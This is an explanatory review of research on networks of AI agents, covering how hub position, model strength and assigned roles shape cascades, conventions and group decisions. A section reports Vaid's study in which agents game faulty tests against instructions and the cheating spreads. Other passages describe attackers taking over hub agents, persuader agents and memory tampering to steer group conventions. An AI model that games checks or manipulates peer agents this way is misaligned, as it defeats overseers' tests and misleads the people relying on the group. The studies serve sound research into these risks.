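The table understates how soon hubs share, because it describes a single decision. In the simulations, an agent decides again each time the number of sharers rises, so small probabilities add up. An agent with a 5% chance of sharing at each of ten successive counts has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of having shared by the tenth. A hub passes through many such counts before it reaches the one where a single decision has even odds.

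Cascades started more easily in the network with hubs. Baumann and Starnini calculated that the post about limiting migration would reach half the agents there if 6% shared it at the outset, compared with 10% in the denser random network. For the post about stopping migration, the figures were 13% and 21%. These calculations closely matched the full simulations. Hubs may not explain the whole difference, since the network with hubs also had slightly more links.

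Every run began with randomly chosen agents, so the experiment does not show whether hubs are better at starting cascades. Baumann and Starnini note that their theory could predict the effect of starting with hubs, but they did not test it.

The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared, the agent passed on the post about guns 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time. Under Watts's condition, a single starter can set off a cascade only if each new sharer, acting alone, persuades more than one other agent on average. In the sparse network, this average was 0.79 for the post about guns and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the other posts. A single starter would therefore usually fail even with the post about guns, but about 16 starters among 1,000 agents were enough for that post to reach 73% of the network.

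A developer who tests agents in one setting could badly misjudge how they will behave in another. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and applied it to everyone. When they matched the fraction of sharers, the calculation predicted a large cascade in every network, even with the smallest number of starters they considered, but when they matched the count, it predicted that the post would hardly spread. They conclude that developers should measure agents with the numbers of contacts they will have in use, and that in unequal networks the hubs' responses affect the outcome most.

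These agents ran on one small model, had no memory and did not know who had shared the post, which can matter a great deal. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked an agent running on another small model whether it accepted a weather forecast that some of its ten peers had already accepted. The agent had even odds of accepting a plausible forecast when three expert peers had accepted it, but it took about nine unreliable peers to reach the same odds. Agents instructed to be credulous needed only one peer, and agents instructed to be highly skeptical never accepted the forecast. A hub known as an expert could therefore sway agents that would ignore several ordinary contacts.

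### What a stubborn hub is worth

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested hubs directly in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Their agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate 10,000 agents without querying a model at every step, the researchers used tables of how likely each of four models was to choose each word, given every possible memory. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are now old.

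Once all the agents agreed on one word, the researchers made some of them use the other word permanently. They looked for the smallest share of these committed agents that would convert everyone else at least half the time. The table shows the results for their most unequal network, in which agents have between 4 and 100 contacts.

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed | Mean share needed |
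| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with the most contacts | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 34.9% | 36.6% |

Measured by the median, an attacker who controls hubs needs a sixth as many agents, though that is still 260 out of 10,000. The advantage is smaller when measured by the mean, because some conventions were very hard to overturn from any position. The three positions ranked in the same order in every condition.

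The medians suggest that overturning a convention typically takes a group of agents with about a sixth of all contacts, however many contacts each agent has. Agents with at least 36 contacts make up 2.5% of this network and have 55 contacts on average, compared with 8.6 for all agents, so they account for 2.5% × 55/8.6, or about 16%, of all contacts. A random 16% of agents also accounts for about 16%, and the 35% with the fewest contacts account for about 17%. This is a rough calculation, since the medians combine different models and words.

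If it is right, the hubs' advantage is only proportional to their number of contacts, which does not meet Watts and Dodds's test for influentials. Hubs would still be the obvious target for an attacker who can take over any agent with equal effort.

The choice of model and word could matter more than position. Populations of Llama agents abandoned some words when only 1 to 32 of the 10,000 agents were committed to the alternative. In 27 other conditions, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed.

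Without committed agents, the network seldom affected which word won. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. Hubs reached a given rate of matching slightly earlier than other agents, mainly because they had far more encounters.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, goes further and argues that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. The study measured how eight small models revise their confidence in a statement after hearing a peer's opinion, and used the results to simulate 10,000 agents. In the simulation, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the group's final average belief. In networks of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the average belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from zero to one, while changing the model moved it by up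 to 0.82. One of these networks was a star, so even a single central hub made little difference to the average.

The reason is that the models sometimes moved beyond every opinion they had seen, or away from their peer's opinion, instead of averaging what they heard. If each exchange raises the average belief by 0.01, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 60 exchanges per agent, whatever its network. In this way, groups running on four of the eight models came to rate well-known falsehoods as more likely true than false, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

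Dhayalkar also tested groups in which up to 10% of the agents held permanently to the truth. These committed agents moved the final average by at most 0.15, though they often prevented the group from agreeing. The results may differ from those of Passaro and colleagues because 10% is less than the 16% that randomly placed agents typically needed in the naming game, and because Dhayalkar did not test committed agents at hubs. The tasks also differ, since agents in the naming game gain by matching one another, while Dhayalkar's agents judged whether a statement was true. In both studies, the model usually determined where a group ended up if nobody was trying to steer it. Only Passaro and colleagues tested whether the position of agents trying to steer the group matters.

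Other experiments give a mixed picture of position:

- *More voices.* In *Colosseum* (2026), several agents in a scheduling task repeated the same false claim about another agent. Belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, in most of the networks tested. The group's performance on the task suffered less.
- *Central and peripheral sources.* *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) tracked false answers for five rounds in a network that the agents had formed and the researchers then froze. Answers from central agents spread faster and further, while those from peripheral agents often died out.
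- *A persuader at the hub.* *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) put a single persuader in the most-followed position of five small networks copied from Twitter. In the densest one, 22% to 52% of the other agents moved clearly towards the persuader's view, depending on the model. In the sparser ones, 69% to 83% did.

The last result may reflect competition for space in each agent's limited feed, since agents in a dense network follow many others. The researchers did not test a persuader in a random position, so the experiment does not show how much the hub position contributed. When they added a second persuader with the opposite view, the agents ended up close to the views their model would have produced without any discussion.

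### When agents read only a few sources

An agent with many contacts may not read everything they send. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish what an agent could read from what actually influences it. They give each source a score, which is higher if the reader hears from it often and if it is central to the network. The reader then divides its attention in proportion to

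score^(1/β),

where β is the width of its attention.

Suppose that three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a width of 1, they get 50%, 30% and 20% of an agent's attention. The first source's share falls to 39% at a width of 3, and rises to 81% at a width of 0.3 and more than 99% at a width of 0.1. In the experiments, each agent saw only the smallest set of sources that together had 90% of its attention, so at a width of 0.1 this agent would see only the first source.

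The researchers tested this on a reasoning task in which 24 agents had to combine separate clues. The hub ran on the same model as the other agents but was confident in the wrong answer. Accuracy, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.64 higher with wide attention than with narrow attention. In Werewolf, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden adversary, the difference was 0.61. When the researchers removed the misleading hub, accuracy did not collapse, even with narrow attention.

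An agent's links therefore do not determine its influence, since the same hub with the same links could mislead nearly everyone or be outweighed by the rest of the group. But the researchers set the width of attention and made it favour central agents, and they did not measure how widely a language model reads without these settings. Narrow attention did not cause herding in tests without the preference for central agents. The results apply most directly to systems in which software selects messages for each agent, such as a platform that ranks posts by their authors' popularity.

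Wide attention does not make everyone equally influential either. In a simplified model in which agents repeatedly average what they read, Liu and colleagues show that a group with very wide attention is as accurate as

(Σ dᵢ)² / Σ dᵢ²

independent agents, where dᵢ is the degree of agent i. If all ten agents in a group have the same degree, this equals ten. In a star of ten agents, the centre has a degree of 9 and the others have a degree of 1, so the result is 18²/90, or 3.6. The star wastes almost two thirds of what the agents know, even though the centre is honest and every agent reads all its contacts. If attention is narrow and every other agent's top source is the same hub, the figure can't exceed eight however large the group is.

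Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that works without changing the links. Each source has a "price" that reduces its weight with every reader. The price rises when the source receives more than the average share of attention and falls when it receives less. With narrow attention and a misleading hub, adjusting the prices once per round raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.61 on the reasoning task, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 in the shorter Werewolf games.

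The prices depend on popularity, not accuracy, so they would also reduce the influence of a hub that was right, which could be harmful. In another of the experiments, which mixed stronger and weaker models, groups coordinated better when the stronger agents were at the centre than when they were at the edge.

### Cheating without hubs

The largest recent experiment on harmful behaviour did not involve hubs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems they could not pass honestly, because one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade them to write code that produced this answer just to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

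Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12%.

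Every agent saw six neighbours, so the network had no hubs. The experiment shows that cheating can spread without hubs, but not whether a hub would have spread it further. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Some of the cheating on the first problem did not come from copying. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when they saw no earlier work.

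This half-hearted contagion also bears on the dispute about random links. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were linked to one another, though the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite in networks of 30 agents, where the weather forecast reached 67% of agents on average when neighbours were linked to one another and 43% when links were mostly random.

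Centola and Macy's distinction between simple contagion, which needs only one contact, and complex contagion, which needs several, could explain this. In another of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when only one of six teammates' submissions was a cheat. In the networks of Banerjee and Moghaddas, agents rarely accepted the forecast without support from several neighbours. A hub gives each of its contacts only one example, so its usefulness for spreading something among AI agents probably depends on whether one example is enough.

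Agents with equal numbers of links can still differ greatly in how much they pass on. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) simulated 128 agents with five links each and used instructions to give them 32 personalities. The personalities fell into two groups, one that shared news about 5% of the time and one that shared it about 82% of the time. This shows how a minority of agents could do most of the relaying without having more contacts than the rest. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and newer models may follow such instructions differently.

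In Vaid's smaller teams, the most influential part of the system was an automated check rather than an agent. It marked each submission as accepted or rejected in a record that the agents shared. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label mattered even after an honest agent had posted a warning: 82% then cheated if the cheat was marked as accepted, and 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. The choice of model can matter just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

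## Experiments on which AI agents become influential

An AI agent can be influential because many others read its messages, or because of the model it runs on. The experiments described so far cannot easily separate these two causes, because the researchers fixed the links and usually ran every agent in a group on the same model. Some later experiments let agents choose their own links, and another mixes strong and weak models in a group where no agent has better links than the others.

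### Networks that grow by persuasion

Yiming Zhang and Vikram Krishnamurthy, in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents decide how much to listen to one another. Each network starts with four unconnected agents, two of each of two types that differ in model, role or both. The agents must answer a question, but each holds only one of five pieces of text that together contain the answer, so they have a reason to consult others.

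The network then grows for 100 steps, with up to three new links per step. For each possible link, one agent writes a paragraph to persuade another to collaborate. The receiver can refuse, but if it accepts, it grants the sender up to 100 tokens, up to three extra rounds of messages and one of several levels of reasoning effort. These grants set the strength of the link from sender to receiver, and the researchers rescale them so that every step adds the same total. The researchers describe networks of 100 agents, but with the settings they list, a new agent joins in only about half of the steps, so a typical network would end with about 54 agents.

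When the two types of agent differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model was usually more influential. GPT-4.1 outranked GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash outranked Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Llama 3.1 70B outranked Llama 3.1 8B. Proprietary models were also generally more influential than open models from other developers. The gaps varied in size with the task and the pair of models.

Assigned roles could reverse this order. When every agent ran on the same Gemini model, agents told to explain answers became more influential than agents told to verify them, and agents told to argue for a position became more influential than those told to argue against it. They remained more influential even when the researchers gave the other role a stronger Gemini model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, because capable agents stay at the edge of the network. A few words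 of instruction were enough to favour one group of identical agents over another, much as a slight cost advantage determines which of several otherwise identical agents becomes the hub in Galeotti and Goyal's model.

It is less clear what the receivers were responding to. They judge a proposal to collaborate rather than the results of collaborating. Their prompt includes the model and role of both agents, and an instruction to consider how persuasive and confident the sender's paragraph is. A receiver might therefore prefer GPT-4.1 to its smaller version because of the name. An agent told to explain things may also write a more persuasive proposal than one told to check them.

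The measure of influence is also ambiguous. It divides the communication others have granted to a type by the communication the type has granted to others, so a type can score highly either because others listen to it a lot or because it seldom listens to them.

### Effects on accuracy

Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested whether concentrated influence helps by strengthening the links that carry messages from verifiers to explainers. As the links grew stronger, the share of agents giving correct answers rose in the question-answering task but fell in debates. They conclude that concentration helps when the prominent agents are the more reliable ones, as in question answering, and does harm when they are not. True evidence, like false answers, spread further from central agents than from peripheral ones, which fits this conclusion.

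The test does not fully support the conclusion, though, because the two settings differ in their task as well as in who is reliable, so the task could explain the difference. The intervention is also odd because it increases communication from verifiers to explainers, which by the paper's own measure makes verifiers more influential, even though explainers were the prominent type. The results do show that the same change to a network can improve accuracy in one task and reduce it in another.

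### How much of the concentration is built in

Agents in these networks do not choose whom to consider. The software draws possible senders and receivers for them, and draws more of them from whichever type is already prominent. The chance that a sender comes from a given type is

(C + 1.5·n) / (C_all + 1.5·N),

where C is the communication that the type's agents have sent so far, n is the number of agents of that type, and C_all and N are the same quantities for the whole network. After 100 steps, C_all is 300. If each type has 27 agents and one of them accounts for 70% of the communication, that type will supply about 66% of the next senders. Each of its agents is then almost twice as likely to get a hearing as an agent of the other type.

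This rule enlarges any gap that receivers' preferences create. Without a preference, according to the paper's equations, the two types would drift back to an even split. With the experiments' settings, the equations imply that the rule multiplies a small lead by about 2.5 in the long run. For example, a type that would get 54% of the communication if both types were equally visible would end up with about 60%.

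Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend the rule as realistic, because no agent can consider everyone and prominent agents are easier to find. The rule fairly describes a platform that ranks posts by popularity. With this rule, however, the experiment measures the combined effect of the agents' choices and the ranking, and a developer can change the ranking.

The software also picks a type first and then draws an agent of that type at random, so a popular agent is no more likely to be drawn than an unpopular one of the same type. Each type makes up about half of the network, so the dominance of one type doesn't mean that a few agents dominate. The researchers report that a small number of agents had many more links than the rest, but agents that joined early had more chances to form links, which could explain at least part of that inequality.

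### Hubs without extra visibility

Other experiments show that hubs can form without such a rule. Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, grew networks of 200 agents in which each newcomer saw every existing agent, along with a list of that agent's contacts, and chose one to connect to. All the models they tested chose well-connected agents more often than chance, though the preference was weakest in GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to pick the best-connected agent, which produced networks close to a star. When newcomers saw only how many contacts each agent had, every model produced star-like networks.

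Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, showed new agents 10 or 50 existing members, picked at random regardless of popularity, and how many connections each had. The four models tested still mostly chose the members with the most connections. This preference is stronger than in the standard theory of how hubs form, in which a member with twice as many connections is only twice as likely to attract the next one.

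Sample size limited how large hubs could become. In a network of 1,500 members, a given hub appears in one in 30 samples of 50 but only one in 150 samples of 10, so hubs had more links when newcomers saw 50 members. A platform could therefore keep its hubs smaller by showing each agent a short random list, even if the agents always preferred the most popular member on it.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may have preferred popular agents partly because popularity was the only information they had. When the researchers added a personal attribute such as age, religious practice or political orientation, the models weighed popularity against similarity, and members with the same attribute tended to cluster together.

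Papachristou and Yuan measured this trade-off by asking agents to choose contacts in real social networks. They removed some friendships from Facebook data on American universities, then let an agent choose between a former friend and 14 other people. For GPT-4o Mini in the Caltech network, a candidate with twice the popularity score was about 1.3 times as likely to be chosen, other things being equal, and one with twice the similarity score was about 4.4 times as likely. In a company's phone and text network, however, agents avoided similar candidates because employees preferred to connect with managers, and popularity affected most models' choices more than it did in the Facebook data.

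Even an agent's name can make it a hub. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023), agents running on GPT-3.5 formed extremely centralized networks because the model tended to produce some names more readily than others. Renaming the agents removed this bias, and the networks then ranged from random to having a few large hubs. The models in these three studies are now old, but hiding or shuffling names is an easy check for any experiment of this kind.

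### Contacts without a list

All these experiments give agents a list of candidates or choose candidates for them. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, argue that such a list shapes the network that forms. They instead gave 50 agents memories and different personalities, and let them communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had no task and could contact anyone or no one.

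Nearly all the agents were in contact with others in the first few hours, but by hour 65 the connected core of the network had shrunk to a few pairs. This happened in all ten runs, which began from the same starting point. Some pairs also recurred, and pairs that appeared in at least five runs were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict.

Freedom to choose contacts therefore does not always produce lasting hubs. But the outcome depends on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air kept more partners, and the recurring pairs appeared only in the main set-up. The agents also had no task, and an agent with no question to answer has no reason to seek out whoever knows most. Alisch and colleagues expect broader networks when agents share a task. Some studies have found unusually concentrated cores on live platforms, which are larger than this simulated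 world and rank posts differently.

None of these studies tests Galeotti and Goyal's explanation of hubs, in which agents spend resources on links and choose the partners that save them the most work. In the experiments with lists, agents link to popular agents even though those agents know nothing special. The difference is clearest when both sides must agree to a link. This requirement undermines hubs in Galeotti and Goyal's model because both sides then spend resources on the link. When Papachristou and Yuan required consent, the chosen agents always gave it, but accepting a link used none of their resources. A hub that had to spend tokens on each of its contacts might be more selective.

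### Strong models without better links

An agent can also be influential because of the model it runs on, even when its position in the network gives it no advantage. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 agents that met in random pairs, so each agent was equally likely to speak to any other. Eight agents ran on each of three models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

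The agents play a version of the naming game with three meaningless labels, such as "fmhja". Each agent's memory holds the last 20 labels it has received, and starts with 20 copies of the label assigned to its model. In each interaction, one agent chooses a label and another adds it to its memory. The prompt mentions no reward for agreeing. It also does not reveal which agent used which label, so agents cannot defer to a famous model, which was possible in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks.

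The researchers ran 108 trials with each of seven model families. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78% of its trials, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In the three families with downloadable weights, the smallest model won only 7% to 9% of its trials.

Contests between two models, with 12 agents each, gave similar results. The stronger model won 67% of trials in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% in the Claude family and 83% in the Qwen 3.5 family. These agents remembered only six labels. Longer memories generally increased the larger model's advantage in the families with downloadable weights. The larger of two Qwen 2.5 models won 56% of trials when agents remembered six labels and 92% when they remembered forty.

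No model clearly won when Minegishi and colleagues mixed models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%. This makes it doubtful that general ability determines influence. Gemma 4 31B scores 85% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69%, yet they won about equally often. Benchmark scores predicted influence within a family, where they rise with size, but not between these two models.

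### Amplifying the majority

The proposed explanation is that larger models exaggerate whatever majority they find in their memory. Suppose that an agent remembers only two labels and that one of them fills a share m of its memory. Minegishi and colleagues estimate the probability that the agent says this label as

m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1),

where w is the model's "assertion strength". If w is zero, an agent with a memory that is 60% one label says that label 60% of the time. If w is higher, it says the label more often. The table applies the formula to the strengths they estimated, leaving aside a separate tendency to repeat the latest label.

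| Family | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 | 77% (w = 3.44) | 75% (w = 3.19) | 72% (w = 2.52) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 74% (w = 2.91) | 67% (w = 1.55) | 61% (w = 0.22) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 74% (w = 3.01) | 69% (w = 1.92) | 64% (w = 0.80) |

To see how this makes one label win, suppose half of a group runs on the largest Qwen 3.5 model and half on the smallest, and every agent's memory is still 60% its own model's label. Each label then makes up half of the group's memory. But the large model's agents say their own label 74% of the time, and the small model's agents say the large model's label 39% of the time. The large model's label therefore makes up about 56% of what the agents hear next, and its lead grows as they store what they hear.

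Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models do this because they are better at picking up patterns from their context, but did not test that directly. They also estimated the strengths from the same trials whose winners they wanted to explain, so the match shows that their account is consistent with those trials but doesn't establish that it can predict a new contest. For the proprietary models, they could not distinguish the large model from the middle one using the same method.

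The account also fails when the smallest model wins, because it assumes that each label spreads with the strength of the model that started with it. But once a weak model's label has become the majority in a strong agent's memory, the strong agent spreads that label too.

### How small a minority can lead

In the three-model groups, eight of the 24 agents ran on the strongest model. They had no more contacts than the other agents, yet their label usually won. So a minority can lead a group without containing a hub. A law of the few based on connections doesn't cover this case, and a developer who mapped only the links in such a group could not identify the eight most influential agents.

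However, the experiments did not test minorities of less than a third in large groups, and the explanation suggests a limit. If a single strong agent were among 23 weak ones that all used another label, it would listen about once per round, so after roughly 11 rounds more than half of its 20 memory slots would hold the others' label. From then on, it would repeat that label more reliably than the weak agents do. Even agents that never changed their word typically had to make up 16% of the population in Passaro and colleagues' naming game when their positions were random. Strong agents, which can switch labels, might need to make up an even larger share.

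An agent's links and its model could also have opposite effects on its influence. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, an agent with a weaker model could end up at the centre because it had a favoured role. Minegishi and colleagues did not vary the network, so it is unclear whether a weak model at a hub would prevail over strong models around it. In a common design, a strong model coordinates cheaper workers, so the coordinator would have both advantages.

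No label in the naming game was more correct than another, which makes the game a good model of choices such as file formats or variable names. The strong model's label came from the researchers, who put it in the agents' memories before the game began. Anyone who can write to the memories of the strongest agents may therefore have more influence over a group's conventions than the network of links would suggest.

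## Experiments in which each AI agent holds a different piece

Alaa and colleagues' model assumes that whatever one agent knows reaches every agent it is connected to. Among language models, information often doesn't spread this fully, even when all the agents in a group can talk to each other. Researchers test this by dividing the facts needed for a decision among several agents, letting them talk, and comparing the group with a single agent that has all the facts. These experiments show whether a group can combine its facts and when a hub helps, but not how many agents would choose to gather information, because the researchers hand out the facts.

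### A choice that no agent can get right alone

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985 to study discussion in human groups. In this task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the facts that members hold privately.

Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers, A and B. Supplier B has two advantages, and all three agents know both. Supplier A has three equally important advantages, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore counts two points for B and one for A, and all three vote for B. If they shared what they knew, they would count three points for A and two for B.

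All three agents must share their facts before everyone prefers A. If only agent 1 shares its fact, agents 2 and 3 each see a tie, while agent 1 still prefers B. If agent 2 then shares its fact, agent 3 prefers A, but the other two see a tie. The agents also don't know that their information differs, so a unanimous first vote gives them little reason to keep talking.

The private facts do not overlap, and they are strongly complementary for this decision. Someone who starts with only the common facts would still choose B after learning one private fact, and would need all three to choose A. This makes the task harder than any in the network models, where each extra unit of information is worth something by itself.

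### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people: a city across a bridge, a town beyond a tunnel, or a hill. The facts given to all four agents count against the hill, because a mudslide has blocked its walking trails and the school there lacks privacy. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. None of these four facts rules out a route by itself, but the first two together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel.

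Li and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly in groups of four. When the facts were divided among the agents, they chose correctly after discussion 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% alone with all the facts. A model's score alone was a poor guide to its score in a group. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in a group than alone. These models are now old, but later experiments show that newer ones also choose correctly much less often when the facts are divided.

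People find such tasks hard too. On three of them, people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time when they had all the facts. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%.

Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. The researchers had only five tasks for each group size above four, so the exact decline is uncertain.

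To find out what was going wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents talked on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicate | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with a secretary agent that summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
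| Every agent discloses everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents therefore failed mainly because they did not share their facts. Once the facts were shared, both models could nearly always combine them. But when the researchers simply told GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, accuracy on three tasks reached only 47%.

The secretary, a pure connector, helped Gemini a lot and GPT-4.1 only a little. But a secretary that never asks questions can only repeat what the agents have said, so it cannot recover facts they haven't mentioned.

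### Why agents keep facts to themselves

In many failed discussions, agents agreed with one another before the private facts came up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled how this happens. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees hides its disagreement with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. Having done so, it comes to believe that answer with probability a. Disagreement that agents do voice makes others reconsider, which corrects beliefs at a net rate γ. A minority with the right answer can then win over the group only if

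c < γ / (γ + a).

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55, so the group can recover as long as its members hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. If agents never came to believe what they said just to agree, hiding disagreement would slow the group down but not prevent it from recovering.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on hidden-profile tasks in which some agents had enough evidence to find the answer alone. The further a group was above its limit, the less it gained from discussion. Models that reason before answering hid disagreement less often than other models did, but adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that contradicted it. Groups gained more from discussion when the same model was used with reasoning switched off.

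Making agents argue does not reliably improve their accuracy. In the HiddenBench experiments, telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% on three tasks, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

The limit in this model arises because agents defer to a visible majority. Mansuri and colleagues find that it disappears when each agent sees only one other agent's answer, because no majority can then outvote a correct statement. This supports using a coordinator that questions agents privately before any of them hears the others, although they did not test one.

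### When agents know that the data is divided

Agents in a hidden-profile task don't know that others have different facts. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty. They divided data equally among 2 to 100 agents, told them what to compute and let them decide whom to contact. The 30 tasks have three levels of difficulty. The easiest, such as finding the largest number, only require combining partial results. Harder ones, such as running totals, depend mainly on an agent's neighbours in the sequence, and the hardest, such as sorting, may require data from everyone. The group succeeds only if every agent gives the right answer.

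DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. The table compares groups running on GPT-OSS-120B with a single agent that had all the data. The single agent also does worse further down the table, because the amount of data grows with the size of the group.

| Agents | Easiest tasks, one agent with all the data | Easiest tasks, group | Hardest tasks, one agent with all the data | Hardest tasks, group |
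| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

In these tests, a single overloaded agent did better than the group at every size, even though dividing the data is supposed to help when there is too much of it for one agent.

The agents talked freely, so silence was not the main problem. In 37% of the runs that the researchers classified, some agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One did so after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents ended with conflicting answers, and in 29% they received all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

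Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents are good at communicating but bad at combining what they receive. The calculation mistakes support this, because the data had arrived, according to the logs. But an agent that stops after hearing from 28 others also has a communication problem, because it hasn't detected that data is missing.

### Collecting the pieces through one agent

Communication uses tokens that agents could use to work alone. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares groups of communicating agents with independent agents that use the same total number of tokens. Its strictest test counts the independent agents as successful if even one of them is right. With a 27-billion-parameter model, groups whose agents forwarded their private facts beat this standard by about a third. When all the agents had the same information, existing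 methods such as debate did not even beat a majority vote among independent agents. This fits the economic models, in which a link is worth its cost only if it brings information that an agent lacks.

He and colleagues also let hubs form. Each agent could read only one message, but it could give this allowance to another agent. Identical agents gave their allowances to a few members, which could then read enough messages to combine the facts. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. When the researchers added this structure to the agents' instructions, groups passed the strictest test with less than half the tokens. The outcome resembles the stars in Alaa and colleagues' model of agents that start with fixed information. However, an agent that can read only one message cannot combine several facts, so the rules made a hub or a chain of relays necessary. The experiment shows that agents can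 organize themselves around hubs, but it does not show that hubs work better than open discussion.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly. They took problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified the facts that were all necessary and together sufficient to solve each one. Answering a payroll tax question, for instance, might require the amount paid to one worker and the rule that applies to it. With eight models and a coordinator that chose whom to question, success was 22.9 points lower when the facts were spread across agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. Of the conditions in these studies, this one comes closest to testing production, but the agents still could not choose what to look for or leave the search to others.

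On 59 financial problems, two Qwen3 models did better when agents took turns speaking than when a coordinator questioned them. The difference was 17.8 points when each agent held one fact and 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the facts. In the second case, the coordinator almost always reached the agents it needed, but it asked narrow questions, and an agent with several relevant facts reported only some of them. Replacing each question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra loss in that case.

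The turn-taking setup still had a hub, because a separate agent read everything and made the decision. The comparison is therefore between a hub that reads whatever the other agents say and one that decides in advance what information to seek.

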